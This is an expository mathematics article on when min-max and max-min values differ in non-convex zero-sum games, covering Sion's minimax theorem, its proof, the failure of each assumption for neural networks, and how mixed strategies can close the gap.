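# The order of min and max in non-convex saddle-point problems: when min-max and max-min values differ

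## What do min-max and max-min mean, and why is min-max never the smaller?

A min-max problem is an optimisation problem with two opposing players. The min player chooses x to make a number f(x, y) small, and the max player chooses y to make it large. One player's gain is the other's loss, so game theorists call this a zero-sum game. Several ways of training neural networks have the same form. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network produces artificial samples, such as images, a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones, and f measures how well the discriminator does. In adversarial training, a classifier plays against an attacker who alters its inputs slightly to make it fail, and f is the classifier's error.

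That description leaves out who moves first. Suppose the min player has to commit to some x, and the max player sees it before answering. Against a given x the max player will pick a best response, meaning a y that makes f(x, y) as large as possible, so the price of committing to x is

F(x) = max over y of f(x, y).

A careful min player picks the x with the smallest F. The number that comes out is the min-max value: min over x of max over y of f(x, y). Now reverse the order. If the max player commits first and the min player answers, committing to y secures only

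G(y) = min over x of f(x, y),

and the best the max player can do is the max-min value, max over y of min over x of f(x, y). The notation is easy to read backwards. The outer word belongs to the player who moves first, and the inner word to the player who gets to look.

For a classifier, the two orders describe different threats. In the min-max order, the defender deploys a classifier and the attacker then tailors alterations of the data to it. In the max-min order, the attacker chooses the alterations first and the defender then fits a classifier to the altered data. Yu's lecture slides, *Optimization for Data Science*, also include the max-min order. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020) point out in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that the standard formulations of GANs and adversarial training are ordered games, in which the generator moves first in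 GANs and the classifier moves first in adversarial training. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) also treats GAN training as a game with a leader and a follower.

### The inequality

The second mover knows more, so moving second should be at least as good as moving first. Calder (2025) motivates the inequality this way in *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem*, and the proof takes only a few lines.

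1. Take any x₀ and any y₀. They need not be good choices.
2. G(y₀) ≤ f(x₀, y₀), because G(y₀) is the smallest payoff possible against y₀, and x₀ is only one of the candidates.
3. f(x₀, y₀) ≤ F(x₀), because F(x₀) is the largest payoff possible against x₀, and y₀ is only one of the candidates.
4. So G(y₀) ≤ F(x₀) for every pair. Now let y₀ be the choice that makes G largest and x₀ the choice that makes F smallest. The left side becomes the max-min value and the right side the min-max value.

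The chapter *Games and Duality* in Rockafellar's *Fundamentals of Optimization* (1997) interprets the same chain in terms of dollar payments between two players. The players reveal their choices simultaneously, and Player 1 pays Player 2 f(x, y). By minimising F, Player 1 guarantees paying no more than the min-max value. By maximising G, Player 2 guarantees receiving at least the max-min value. Both guarantees apply to the same payment, so the max-min value cannot exceed the min-max value. The gap is the min-max value minus the max-min value. When it is positive, these cautious choices guarantee only that the payment lies between the two values.

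The four lines don't require f to be continuous or convex, or the choices to be numbers. A function h is convex if h(ta + (1 − t)b) ≤ t·h(a) + (1 − t)·h(b) for all a and b and every t between 0 and 1. This means that its value part-way between two points is never above the corresponding weighted average of its values at the ends, as with a bowl. A function is concave if the inequality is reversed, as with a dome. Convexity matters a great deal for whether the two values are equal, but min-max is never the smaller even without it.

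The proof requires every x to be available against every y. Suppose both players choose from {0, 1}, f(x, y) = x, and the second mover must copy the first. If the min player goes first, they pick 0 and the payoff is 0. If the max player goes first, they pick 1, the min player must copy, and the payoff is 1. Min-max is now smaller than max-min because only the first mover has a choice. *Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints* (2021) studies games where one player's choice restricts the other's, and uses the inequality in the special case where there is no such restriction.

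The players must also have directly opposed goals, with one minimizing the same quantity the other maximizes. Yu contrasts this with a market in which two firms make the same product at no cost and the price is 4 minus their total output. If one firm commits first, it produces 2, its rival's best reply is 1, the price is 1, and they earn 2 and 1. If they chose simultaneously, each would produce 4/3 and earn 16/9, so moving first helps the leader here, which it never can in a zero-sum game.

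A smallest value may not exist. If x can be any real number and f(x, y) = eˣ, the min player can bring the payoff as close to 0 as desired but never reach it. In such cases, inf (the greatest lower bound) replaces min and sup (the least upper bound) replaces max. The proof stays the same because its middle lines use only the fact that these are bounds. The values can even be infinite. In another of Yu's examples, f(x, y) = xy and the players may choose any real numbers except 0, so min-max is +∞ and max-min is −∞. Jin and colleagues note that when f is continuous and both sets of choices are closed and bounded, a best first move and a best response to it always exist, so inf and sup are not needed.

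### Three games with a gap

In matching pennies, the min player chooses x and the max player chooses y, each either heads (1) or tails (−1). The max player's payoff is f(x, y) = xy, a win of 1 if the coins match and a loss of 1 if they differ. If the min player moves first, the max player matches the coin, so the min-max value is 1. If the max player moves first, the min player chooses the opposite face, so the max-min value is −1 and the gap is 2. Calder considers a version in which the min player may choose any number in [−1, 1] while the max player is still limited to 1 or −1. The max player's best payoff is then F(x) = |x|, so the min player can choose 0 and reduce min-max to 0. Max-min stays at −1, so the gap shrinks to 1.

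The gap can also occur when the choices are continuous and the function is smooth. Let x and y both lie in [0, 1] and let f(x, y) = (x − y)². The min player wants x close to y, and the max player wants y far from x. If the min player commits to x first, the max player picks the endpoint farther from x, so F(x) is the larger of x² and (1 − x)². This is smallest at x = 1/2, so the min-max value is 1/4. If the min player moves second, it can choose x = y, so G(y) = 0 for every y and the max-min value is 0. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, call this "a trivial example" of a game without a solution from which neither player wants to move. The function is convex in x, as the classical theory requires, but it is also convex in y, where the theory requires concavity.

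The third game is f(x, y) = sin(x + y), where x and y can be any real numbers. Whatever x the min player chooses first, the max player can answer with y = π/2 − x and get sin(π/2) = 1. Whatever y the max player chooses first, the min player can answer with x = −π/2 − y and get −1. So min-max is 1, max-min is −1, and the gap of 2 spans the sine's full range. Unlike in hide-and-seek, where the seeker had a best position, all first moves here are equally good, because F is 1 everywhere and G is −1 everywhere. The outcome depends only on which player moves second.

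### Saddle points

A saddle point is a pair (x₀, y₀) from which neither player gains by changing alone:

f(x₀, y) ≤ f(x₀, y₀) ≤ f(x, y₀) for all x and all y.

At a saddle point, each player's choice is a best response to the other's. Game theorists also call this a pure Nash equilibrium, "pure" because each player makes one definite choice. The name "saddle" comes from surfaces like x² − y², which rises from the origin along x and falls along y. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare show two curves on such a surface, one through the max player's best responses and one through the min player's. The curve of maxima lies above the curve of minima except at saddle points, where they meet.

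A saddle point exists if and only if the min-max and max-min values are equal and both outer optima are attained, meaning that some x₀ minimizes F and some y₀ maximizes G. *Games and Duality* proves this using the chain F(x) ≥ f(x, y) ≥ G(y) from the previous argument and the fact that (x₀, y₀) is a saddle point exactly when F(x₀) = f(x₀, y₀) = G(y₀).

Suppose first that (x₀, y₀) is a saddle point. The min-max value is at most F(x₀), which equals G(y₀), which is at most the max-min value. Since the max-min value is never above the min-max value, all four numbers are equal, so x₀ minimizes F and y₀ maximizes G. Conversely, suppose the min-max and max-min values are equal, x₀ minimizes F, and y₀ maximizes G. Then F(x₀) = G(y₀), and f(x₀, y₀) lies between them, so it equals both and (x₀, y₀) is a saddle point.

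None of the three games above has a saddle point. For the sine game, Jin and colleagues use derivatives to show the stronger result that one player can always do better with even a very short move. At any interior saddle point, both slopes must be zero, and the surface must not curve downwards in x or upwards in y. For sin(x + y), the curvatures in x and y are always equal, and wherever the slopes are zero, both curvatures are 1 or both are −1, so one of the curvature conditions fails.

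The condition about attainment is needed because the two values can agree without a saddle point. In a paper on minimax problems and concave-convex functions, Rockafellar notes that a saddle point is sufficient for agreement but not necessary. In the game eˣ, for example, both values are 0, but no x attains them, so there is no saddle point. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that deciding whether even an approximate saddle point exists is NP-hard, including for smooth functions. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

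### Equal values, different answers

The saddle point in the theorem combines two best first moves, each found independently of the other. If a game has several saddle points, one can therefore take x from one and y from another and still have a saddle point. But pairing a best first move with a best response to it may not give a saddle point, even when the min-max and max-min values are equal.

Suppose again that f(x, y) = xy, but now let both players choose from the whole interval [−1, 1]. Yu works through this case. Here F(x) = |x| and G(y) = −|y|, so both values are 0 and (0, 0) is the only saddle point. Because the values are equal, someone looking for a good x might solve the max-min problem instead and use the min player's reply. This gives the right value but can give the worst possible x. The max player's best first move is y = 0, which makes the payoff 0 for every x, so every x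 in the interval is a best response, including x = 1. But F(1) = 1, so a min player who committed to x = 1 and then faced the max player's best reply would lose 1, the most that any choice in the interval can lose, while x = 0 would lose nothing.

Yu calls a saddle point stable when this cannot happen to either player. An example is y·eˣ on the same square, which has a saddle point at (−1, 1). The only best response to y = 1 is x = −1, and the only best response to x = −1 is y = 1, so a best reply to a best first move always leads to the saddle point.

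If the values agree and both players have best first moves x₀ and y₀, then (x₀, y₀) is a saddle point, so x₀ is a best response to y₀. If y₀ has only one best response, it must be x₀. *Generalized quantum Chernoff bound* (2025) applies this to telling two sets of quantum states apart, where the min player chooses a measurement to keep the error low and the max player chooses the states. It first finds the hardest pair of states, then shows that the best measurement for distinguishing that pair is optimal for the two sets as a whole. The argument requires the weighted difference of the two states to have full rank because this makes the best measurement unique. Without uniqueness, according to the paper, a given best response is not guaranteed to solve the min-max problem.

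### Weights and functions

In machine learning, x and y are usually the weights of neural networks, so a game may not be convex even when its loss is convex in the networks' outputs. The smallest example has two weights, a and b. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, so on the input 1 its output is v = ab. Let the correct output be 1 and the loss (v − 1)². This loss is convex in v, since it is a parabola, but not in the weights. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give output 1 and loss 0. Their midpoint, (0, 0), gives output 0 and loss 1, whereas a convex function would be at most 0 there.

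The parameter space is the set of possible weights, and the model space is the set of functions (or, for a generator, distributions) that those weights represent. In the example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are two points in parameter space but a single point in model space, since both networks multiply by 1. Averaging the two functions therefore changes nothing, while averaging the two sets of weights produces a network that outputs 0 for every input.

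The non-convexity comes from multiplying the layers together and has little to do with the choice of loss. If a is held fixed, (ab − 1)² is a parabola in b (or a constant, if a is 0). *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) notes that in squared-loss and logistic regression, the loss is always convex in the last layer's weights once the earlier layers are fixed. The loss is no longer convex when all the layers can vary. According to Daskalakis and colleagues, objectives that are neither convex for the min player nor concave for the max player are very common in GANs and in training against attacks.

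Min-max has the same value whether the players choose weights or the functions those weights can represent, and so does max-min. Both searches cover the same payoffs, though the search over weights may list some of them more than once. Rewriting a game in terms of functions can make it convex, but it cannot create or remove a gap between the two values unless it also changes which functions the players can choose.

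## When are the two values guaranteed to be equal, and which assumptions fail?

A minimax theorem gives conditions under which the min-max and max-min values are equal. John von Neumann published the first one in 1928. In its best-known form, each player has a finite list of options and divides a total weight of 1 among them. If the min player puts weight pᵢ on option i, the max player puts weight qⱼ on option j, and aᵢⱼ is the payoff when those two options meet, then the payoff of the whole game is

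f(p, q) = the sum of pᵢ aᵢⱼ qⱼ over all i and j.

Von Neumann proved that the two values of this game are equal for every table of numbers aᵢⱼ. Both players also have best first moves, so the game has a saddle point.

Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, shows that von Neumann's original paper covered more than payoff tables. It allowed any continuous payoff that meets a condition he labelled (K), now called quasi-convexity for the min player and quasi-concavity for the max player. Most later authors mention only the table version. Frenk, Kassay and Kolumbán (2002), in *Equivalent Results in Minimax Theory*, suspect this is because von Neumann's later book with Oskar Morgenstern mentions nothing more general.

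### Sion's theorem

A function h is quasi-convex if, for every number c, the set of points where h ≤ c is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Every convex function is quasi-convex, but so is √|x|, which is not convex because its sides flatten as they rise. The function h is quasi-concave if, for every c, the set of points where h ≥ c is convex.

Quasi-convexity, a weaker condition than convexity, suits the question better. Replacing f by f³, or by any other continuous increasing function of f, does not change either player's preferences, so it cannot create or remove a gap. This replacement always preserves quasi-convexity but can destroy convexity. However, a sum of quasi-convex functions need not be quasi-convex, which is a drawback in machine learning, where the loss is usually a sum over training examples. For example, √|x| and √|x − 1| are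 both quasi-convex, but their sum equals 1 at x = 0 and x = 1 and about 1.41 halfway between them.

Maurice Sion combined quasi-convexity with a weakened form of continuity. A function is lower semicontinuous if the sets where it is at most c are closed. It may jump, but at the jump it has to take the lower value. For an upper semicontinuous function, the sets where it is at least c are closed, and it takes the higher value at a jump. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved that

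inf over x of sup over y of f(x, y) = sup over y of inf over x of f(x, y)

under these conditions:

- Both players' choice sets are convex, and at least one of them is compact (for finitely many variables, closed and bounded).
- For each fixed y, f is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in x.
- For each fixed x, f is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in y.

The sets may be infinite-dimensional, so the players can choose functions as well as lists of numbers. Only one of the two sets needs to be compact. For example, take f(x, y) = xy with x in [−1, 1] and y any real number. If the min player commits first to any x other than 0, the max player can make the payoff as large as it likes, so the min player chooses x = 0 and the min-max value is 0. If the max player commits first to some y, the min player can reduce the payoff to −|y|, so the max player chooses y = 0 and the max-min value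 is also 0.

### Why the theorem holds

Sion's proof relies on a lemma from topology. Komiya (1988), in *Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem*, found a shorter argument that can be followed almost entirely by picturing sets. Suppose the min player's set is the compact one, and pick any number α below the min-max value. We only need to find one move y₀ that guarantees the max player more than α. The max-min value is then at least α, and since α can be arbitrarily close to the min-max value, the two values must be equal.

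For each y, let L(y) be the set of x with f(x, y) ≤ α, which are the min player's good answers to y. No x is a good answer to every y, because the max player could get at most α against such an x, and α is below the min-max value. The proof has to show from this that some y has no good answer.

1. *Reduce the problem to finitely many moves.* By lower semicontinuity, each L(y) is a closed subset of a compact set. If closed subsets of a compact set have no point common to all of them, then some finite number of them already have no common point. So there are moves y₁, …, yₙ such that no x is a good answer to all n.

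2. *Deal with two moves.* Suppose L(y₁) and L(y₂) do not overlap, and let z travel along the segment from y₁ to y₂. Quasi-concavity in y makes f(x, z) at least as large as the smaller of f(x, y₁) and f(x, y₂). A good answer to z is therefore a good answer to y₁ or to y₂, which means that L(z) lies inside the two sets taken together. Quasi-convexity in x makes L(z) convex, so it is in one piece, and a set in one piece cannot lie partly in each of two separate closed sets. It lies entirely in L(y₁) or entirely in L(y₂). If L(z) were never empty, it would start in L(y₁), end in L(y₂), and have to switch at some point z*. Take an x in L(z*). By upper semicontinuity, f(x, z) stays below a level just above α for every z near z*, on both sides of the switch. That would put x in slightly enlarged copies of both L(y₁) and L(y₂), which still do not overlap if the enlargement is small enough. This is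 impossible, so L(z) is empty for some z.

3. *Add the remaining moves one by one.* With three moves, restrict the min player to L(y₃), which is itself compact and convex. Within it, L(y₁) and L(y₂) have no common point, so step 2 supplies a z with no good answer inside L(y₃). Now L(z) and L(y₃) do not overlap, and a second use of step 2 supplies y₀. The same trick works for any finite number of moves.

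Frenk and Kassay (2004) note in *The Level Set Method of Joó and its Use in Minimax Theory* that a related proof needs only two properties of convex sets, namely that they are connected and that their intersections are also convex. Convexity is therefore a convenient way to ensure that the sets and their intersections are connected. *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs*, by Simons, reports that Wu had already replaced convexity with connectedness conditions in 1959, so the two values are also equal in some games without convexity.

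Calder proves a narrower theorem, for continuous convex-concave payoffs on compact convex sets, by averaging. Given a pair (x, y), let v be any move available to the max player and u any move available to the min player. Calder takes the difference f(x, v) − f(u, y), sets it to zero if it is negative, squares it, and adds up the results over all u and v. The total is zero exactly when (x, y) is a saddle point. If the smallest total were positive, convexity and concavity would imply that a small step from that pair towards some other pair reduces it further, so the smallest total must be zero. This proof uses the full strength of convexity because it compares averages of payoffs, whereas Komiya's uses only whether payoffs lie above or below a level.

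### Without concavity, the best response can jump

The game (x − y)² on [0, 1], whose min-max value is 1/4 and max-min value is 0, meets all of Sion's conditions except quasi-concavity in y. At x = 1/2, the payoff is at least 1/4 only when y = 0 or y = 1, and those two points do not form a convex set.

A saddle point would have to lie on both players' best-response curves, and here the curves never meet. The min player's best response to y is x = y, a diagonal line across the square. The max player's best response is y = 1 when x is below 1/2 and y = 0 when x is above it. At x = 1/2 the two endpoints are equally good, and the best response jumps from 1 to 0. The diagonal crosses x = 1/2 at y = 1/2, in the middle of the jump, where the max player's payoff is 0, the lowest possible.

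Von Neumann's proof rules out such jumps. As Kjeldsen explains it, condition (K) and continuity make the best responses to any move a closed interval, and this interval cannot move past a value without containing it at some point as the opponent's move changes. Von Neumann used this to show that some move is a best response to one of its own best responses, so the two moves form a saddle point.

Replacing y² with y in the expanded payoff x² − 2xy + y² restores the missing interval. The new payoff agrees with the old one at y = 0 and y = 1 but is linear in y, with slope 1 − 2x. The max player still prefers 1 when x is below 1/2 and 0 when x is above it, but at x = 1/2 the slope is zero, so every y in [0, 1] is a best response. A vertical line now joins the two halves of the curve and crosses the diagonal at (1/2, 1/2), and the min-max and max-min values are both 1/4.

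### Without convex sets, there may be no compromise move

The payoff xy is linear in each variable, so a gap in matching pennies can only come from the choice sets. In Calder's version, where x is in [−1, 1] and y is either −1 or 1, the min-max value is 0 and the max-min value is −1. Take α = −1/2. The good answers to y = 1 are [−1, −1/2], and the good answers to y = −1 are [1/2, 1]. These sets do not overlap, so in step 2 of the proof we look for a move between −1 and 1 that has no good answer. One such move is y = 0, which makes the payoff 0 for every x, but the max player isn't allowed to choose it.

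A different step of the proof fails if the min player is the one limited to two choices. With x equal to −1 or 1 and y anywhere in [−1, 1], the min-max value is 1 and the max-min value is 0. Let α = 1/2. The only good answer to y = 1 is x = −1, and the only good answer to y = −1 is x = 1. At y = 0 both are good answers, so L(0) consists of two separate points, one in L(1) and the other in L(−1), but the proof needs one of those sets to contain all of L(0). Both steps of the proof hold when each player can choose any point in [−1, 1], which is why xy has a saddle point on the full square.

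### Without semicontinuity, one bad point is enough

Sion gives an example in which both sets are [0, 1]. The payoff is 0 if x = 0 and y < 1/2, or if x = 1 and y ≥ 1/2, and it is 1 otherwise. If the min player moves first, the max player can always choose a y that makes the payoff 1. If the max player moves first, the min player can choose x = 0 or x = 1, whichever makes the payoff 0. The two values therefore differ by 1, even though the sets are compact and convex and the payoff is quasi-convex in x and quasi-concave in y.

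Upper semicontinuity in y fails at y = 1/2. When x = 1, the payoff is 1 for every y below 1/2 but drops to 0 at y = 1/2, where upper semicontinuity requires it to be at least 1. Changing the payoff at the single pair (1, 1/2) from 0 to 1 makes the two values equal, because the max player can then commit to y = 1/2 and get 1 whatever x the min player chooses. This assumption is the least worrying one for ordinary neural networks, because their losses are usually continuous in the weights.

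### Without a compact set, the second mover can always go further

Let f(x, y) = x + y, where x and y can be any real numbers. The function is linear, so it is convex and concave in each variable. If the min player commits to x first, the max player can make y arbitrarily large, so the min-max value is +∞. If the max player commits to y first, the min player can make x arbitrarily negative, so the max-min value is −∞.

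The two values can still differ when the payoff is bounded. Replacing x + y with tanh(x + y), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, gives a bounded, continuous payoff. It meets the quasi-convexity and quasi-concavity conditions because its level sets are half-lines, yet the min-max value is 1 and the max-min value is −1. Step 1 of the proof fails. For x + y, the good answers to y are all the numbers up to α − y. Any finite number of these half-lines share a point, but their endpoints tend to −∞ as y grows, so no number lies in all of them.

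Limiting one player is enough. If x must lie in [0, 1] while y remains free, both values of tanh(x + y) are 1.

### When one move restricts the other

Even the inequality between min-max and max-min failed in the game where the second mover had to copy the first, and it can also fail under milder restrictions. Goktas and Greenwald (2022), in *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, study the payoff f(x, y) = x² + y + 1, where x and y lie in [−1, 1] and must satisfy x + y ≤ 1.

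Suppose the min player goes first. Against a positive x, the largest permitted y is 1 − x, so the payoff is x² − x + 2, which is smallest at x = 1/2. For x at or below 0, the max player can choose y = 1 and get at least 2. The min-max value is therefore 1.75, at (1/2, 1/2). If the max player goes first, the min player's best reply is x = 0, which is always permitted, so the payoff is y + 1. The max player chooses y = 1, and the max-min value is 2. Each player does better by moving first. By choosing x = 1/2, the min player adds 1/4 to the payoff through x² but forces y down by 1/2.

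The proof of the inequality compares both values with the payoff at the pair formed by the two first moves. Here that pair is x = 1/2 and y = 1, which violates the constraint, though the formula still gives a payoff of 2.25. The first comparison, 2 ≤ 2.25, happens to hold. The second, 2.25 ≤ 1.75, fails because the constraint does not allow the max player to choose y = 1 against x = 1/2.

A tighter constraint makes the reversal larger. Goktas and Greenwald (2021) calculate in *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* that with x + y ≤ 0, the min-max value is 3/4 and the max-min value is 3. The payoff is already convex in x and linear in y, and the constraint is linear, so requiring better-behaved functions would not make the two values equal.

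One can remove the constraint by adding a third player, who sets a fine λ ≥ 0 and adds λ(1 − x − y) to the payoff. If the max player breaks the constraint, 1 − x − y is negative, so the third player can make the payoff arbitrarily low by raising the fine. Goktas and Greenwald (2022) prove that under standard conditions the max player and the third player can move simultaneously, but the original min player must still go first. One can't remove that restriction by treating x and λ as the choices of one min player and applying Sion's theorem, because the payoff now contains the product −λx, which isn't quasi-convex in x and λ together.

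GANs and adversarial training normally avoid this problem because the generator's weights do not restrict the discriminator's, and the classifier's weights do not change how far an attacker may alter an image.

### Which assumptions neural networks break

When both players are neural networks, two conditions of Sion's minimax theorem fail. The weights can be any real numbers, so neither player's strategy set is compact, and the payoff is generally neither quasi-convex in one player's weights nor quasi-concave in the other's.

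Compactness is easy to restore by requiring every weight to lie between −B and B, which makes each player's set of choices a closed, bounded and convex box. If the loss is continuous, best first moves and best responses then exist. A large B excludes only networks with extreme weights, but excluding them can change both values if they represent functions that no other networks can. A penalty on large weights can serve the same purpose as the bound. Frenk and Kassay point out that a player's whole set need not be compact, as long as finitely many of the opponent's moves confine that player's good answers to a compact set. If the loss is never negative, adding a multiple of the squared size of the min player's weights meets this condition, because very large weights are then never a good answer.

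But restricting both players to a box does not close a gap that comes from the shape of the payoff. The game sin(x + y) still has a gap of 2 when both players must stay within [−π, π], because whoever moves second can always bring the payoff to 1 when maximising or −1 when minimising. Glicksberg's theorem guarantees equal values for any continuous payoff on compact sets, such as these intervals, once both players may randomise.

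Non-convexity is much harder to repair, and relaxing convexity to quasi-convexity doesn't help. In the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², the loss is at most 1/4 when ab lies between 1/2 and 3/2. This level set consists of two separate bands, one where a and b are both positive and one where both are negative. Step 2 of the proof fails here because it requires the level set to be in one piece.

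Moving to model space solves the problem for that network, because the loss is convex there and the network can multiply its input by any number. Usually, though, it only moves the difficulty from the payoff to the choice set. Consider a network with a single hidden unit, which turns an input t into a·max(0, wt). It can represent max(0, t) and max(0, −t), but no choice of a and w produces their average, |t|/2. The set of available functions therefore isn't convex, and either player may again lack a compromise move, as in matching pennies. Training only the last layer would make the set convex, but the earlier layers would then be fixed and couldn't learn anything.

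Maheshwari, Pimpalkhare and Chatterjee (2025), in *EXOTIC*, offer a partial solution when only concavity is missing. If the payoff is convex in the min player's d variables, and some technical conditions hold, the min-max value equals the max-min value of a different game. In that game, the max player commits to d + 1 candidate moves, the min player responds, and the payoff is the highest that any candidate achieves against the response. For (x − y)², where d = 1, the candidates 0 and 1 are enough to recover the min-max value of 1/4. The result does not apply to a GAN whose loss isn't convex in the generator's weights. Even if the loss were convex, the max player would need a million and one discriminators for a generator with a million weights.

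## Does letting the players randomise remove the difference?

The first mover in matching pennies loses because the second mover sees the coin. If the first mover commits to tossing the coin rather than choosing a face, the second mover knows the odds but not the result, and wins half the time whichever face they choose. The expected payoff is then 0 in both orders, so the gap of 2 disappears.

Game theorists call a probability distribution over a player's choices a mixed strategy, and a single definite choice a pure strategy. For a classifier, a mixed strategy would mean drawing one of several networks at random whenever an input arrives. If the min player draws x from a distribution μ and the max player independently draws y from a distribution ν, the payoff becomes

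E(μ, ν) = the average of f(x, y) over both draws.

The first mover announces a distribution, the second mover responds to it, and then the players draw. The second mover must not see the first mover's draw before responding. If the max player saw x before answering, it would get F(x) every time. The average of F over any distribution is at least the smallest value of F, so the min player would gain nothing by randomising.

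### Why the non-convexity disappears

If a player follows distribution μ₁ with probability t and μ₂ otherwise, the result is another distribution, and its expected payoff against ν is t·E(μ₁, ν) + (1 − t)·E(μ₂, ν). So E is linear in μ however irregular f is, and the same argument makes it linear in ν. The set of distributions is convex even when there are only two underlying choices. Both convexity conditions of Sion's theorem therefore hold. *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games* (Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2020) recasts GAN training as a game over distributions.

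In the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², averaging the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) raised the loss from 0 to 1. A player who tosses a coin to choose between the two networks has an expected loss of 0, because randomising averages the losses rather than the weights.

Sion's theorem also has conditions on compactness and continuity, and these carry over from the original game. If the players' choice sets are compact, so are the sets of distributions over them, provided that two distributions count as close when they give similar averages for every continuous function. If f is continuous, so is E in each distribution. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that when both choice sets are compact and f is continuous,

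min over μ of max over ν of E(μ, ν) = max over ν of min over μ of E(μ, ν),

and both players have a best mixed strategy. This common number is the mixed value of the game. The two sides still agree if f is only upper semicontinuous, or only lower semicontinuous, in x and y jointly, though one of the players may then have no best mixture and min or max becomes inf or sup.

Randomising can fail to remove the difference when the strategy sets are not compact. Consider the game with payoff tanh(x + y), where the min player chooses any real x and the max player any real y. Whatever distribution the min player announces, the max player can bring the expected payoff as close to 1 as they like by choosing a large enough y. If the max player announces first, the min player can push it towards −1. The gap is still 2, so a limit on the size of the weights matters here as much as it did for pure strategies.

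The enlarged game isn't necessarily easier to solve. Suppose the min player has only one option, so that f depends on y alone. The max player then gets the highest average f by putting all the weight on a point where f is highest. Finding that point is exactly as hard as maximising f in the original game, even though the new problem is linear in the distribution.

### What randomising is worth to each player

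Once the first mover has announced a distribution, the second mover gains nothing by randomising, because an average of payoffs is never better than the best of them. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, derive this from the linearity of the expected payoff. Randomising can therefore help only the player who moves first. A min player who may randomise has all the old options and some new ones, which can only lower the min-max value, and in the same way randomising can only raise the max-min value. So

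max-min value ≤ mixed value ≤ min-max value,

an ordering that Cosson and Massoulié (2026), in *The value of random zero-sum games*, write out for payoff tables. It splits the gap into two parts:

gap = (min-max value − mixed value) + (mixed value − max-min value).

The first part is what randomising is worth to the min player, and the second is what it is worth to the max player.

In the game sin(x + y) on [−π, π], the min-max value is 1 and the max-min value is −1 when players use pure strategies. If the min player chooses x = 0 or x = π with equal probability, the expected payoff is half of sin(y) + sin(y + π), which is 0 for every y. The max player can guarantee 0 in the same way, so both values become 0 with mixed strategies, and each player's guaranteed payoff improves by 1.

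The game (x − y)² on [0, 1] comes out differently. If the max player chooses 0 or 1 with equal odds, the expected payoff is

½x² + ½(1 − x)² = (x − ½)² + ¼,

which is at least 1/4 for every x. The min player can already hold the payoff to 1/4 with the pure choice x = 1/2. The mixed value is therefore 1/4, the same as the min-max value, while the max-min value is 0. Randomising is worth 1/4 to the max player and nothing to the min player.

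The min player never needs to randomise if the payoff is convex in x. By convexity, the payoff at the mean of a distribution is at most the average payoff over the distribution, so the min player can replace any mixture with its mean and do at least as well against every y. Similarly, the max player never needs to randomise if the payoff is concave in y.

| Game | Min-max | Mixed value | Max-min | Worth to min player | Worth to max player |
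|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Matching pennies, x anywhere in [−1, 1] | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| sin(x + y) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| (x − y)² on [0, 1] | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The second row is equivalent to matching pennies in which only the min player can randomise, because choosing x between −1 and 1 has the same effect on the expected payoff as playing heads with probability (1 + x)/2.

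Both parts can be large in games with no special structure. In a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns filled with independent standard normal draws, the min-max value is typically about 2.5 and the max-min value about −2.5. Cosson and Massoulié proved that the mixed value of an n-by-n table of this kind has a standard deviation of order 1/n, so here it is usually within a few thousandths of 0.

### How many choices a mixture needs

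In the games above, each player could play optimally by mixing two choices. In the random tables, the best mixtures include many more. Cosson and Massoulié cite a proof that, with high probability, these mixtures use between 10% and 90% of a player's options, and simulations in which the mixtures use about half.

Convexity for one player limits how many choices the other needs. This follows from the result of Maheshwari and colleagues on d + 1 candidate moves, which in symbols is

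min over x of max over y of f(x, y) = max over y₁, …, y_{d+1} of min over x of the largest f(x, yᵢ).

It requires f to be continuous and convex in x, and to grow without limit as x goes to infinity. The min player's set must be closed and convex, and the max player's set must be compact but need not be convex.

The number d + 1 comes from Helly's theorem. For any α below the min-max value, the sets L(y) of x with f(x, y) ≤ α have no point common to all of them, as in Komiya's proof of Sion's theorem, and here they are convex and compact. Helly's theorem says that if compact convex sets in d dimensions have no point in common, then some d + 1 of them have no point in common. So for every x, at least one of the corresponding d + 1 choices of y gives f(x, y) > α.

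For (x − y)², the min player's best reply to two candidates y₁ and y₂ is the midpoint, where both payoffs are ((y₁ − y₂)/2)². This payoff is largest when the candidates are 0 and 1, so these two candidates give the min-max value of 1/4.

The max player can also mix the candidates. Once they are fixed, the payoff is convex in x and linear in the probabilities that the max player assigns to them, so Sion's theorem applies. The max player can therefore commit to the right probabilities in advance and get as much as by picking the best candidate after seeing x. The right probabilities are equal for the candidates 0 and 1, but not always. One of the benchmark games of Maheshwari and colleagues has the payoff xy − y³, with y between −1 and 1 and x in a wider interval, such as [−4, 4]. The two candidates are −1 and 1/2, whose payoffs are 1 − x and x/2 − 1/8. These lines cross at x = 3/4, where both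 equal 1/4. If the max player chooses −1 with probability 1/3 and 1/2 with probability 2/3, the average y is 0, so the expected payoff is 1/4 for every x, whereas the best pure strategy guarantees only 0.

If f is also concave in y, the max player can replace the mixture with its mean, so a single choice is enough. Maheshwari and colleagues recover the ordinary convex-concave minimax theorem from their result. They also warn that a best response to the best candidates gives the correct value but not necessarily a correct x, as in the game xy on [−1, 1]. This problem can't arise if f is strictly convex in x, as (x − y)² is.

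Without convexity, even a smooth game in one dimension may have a solution that no finite mixture reaches. Kubíček and colleagues test their method on the Glicksberg–Gross game, in which x and y lie in [0, 1] and

f(x, y) = (1 + x)(1 + y)(1 − xy)/(1 + xy)².

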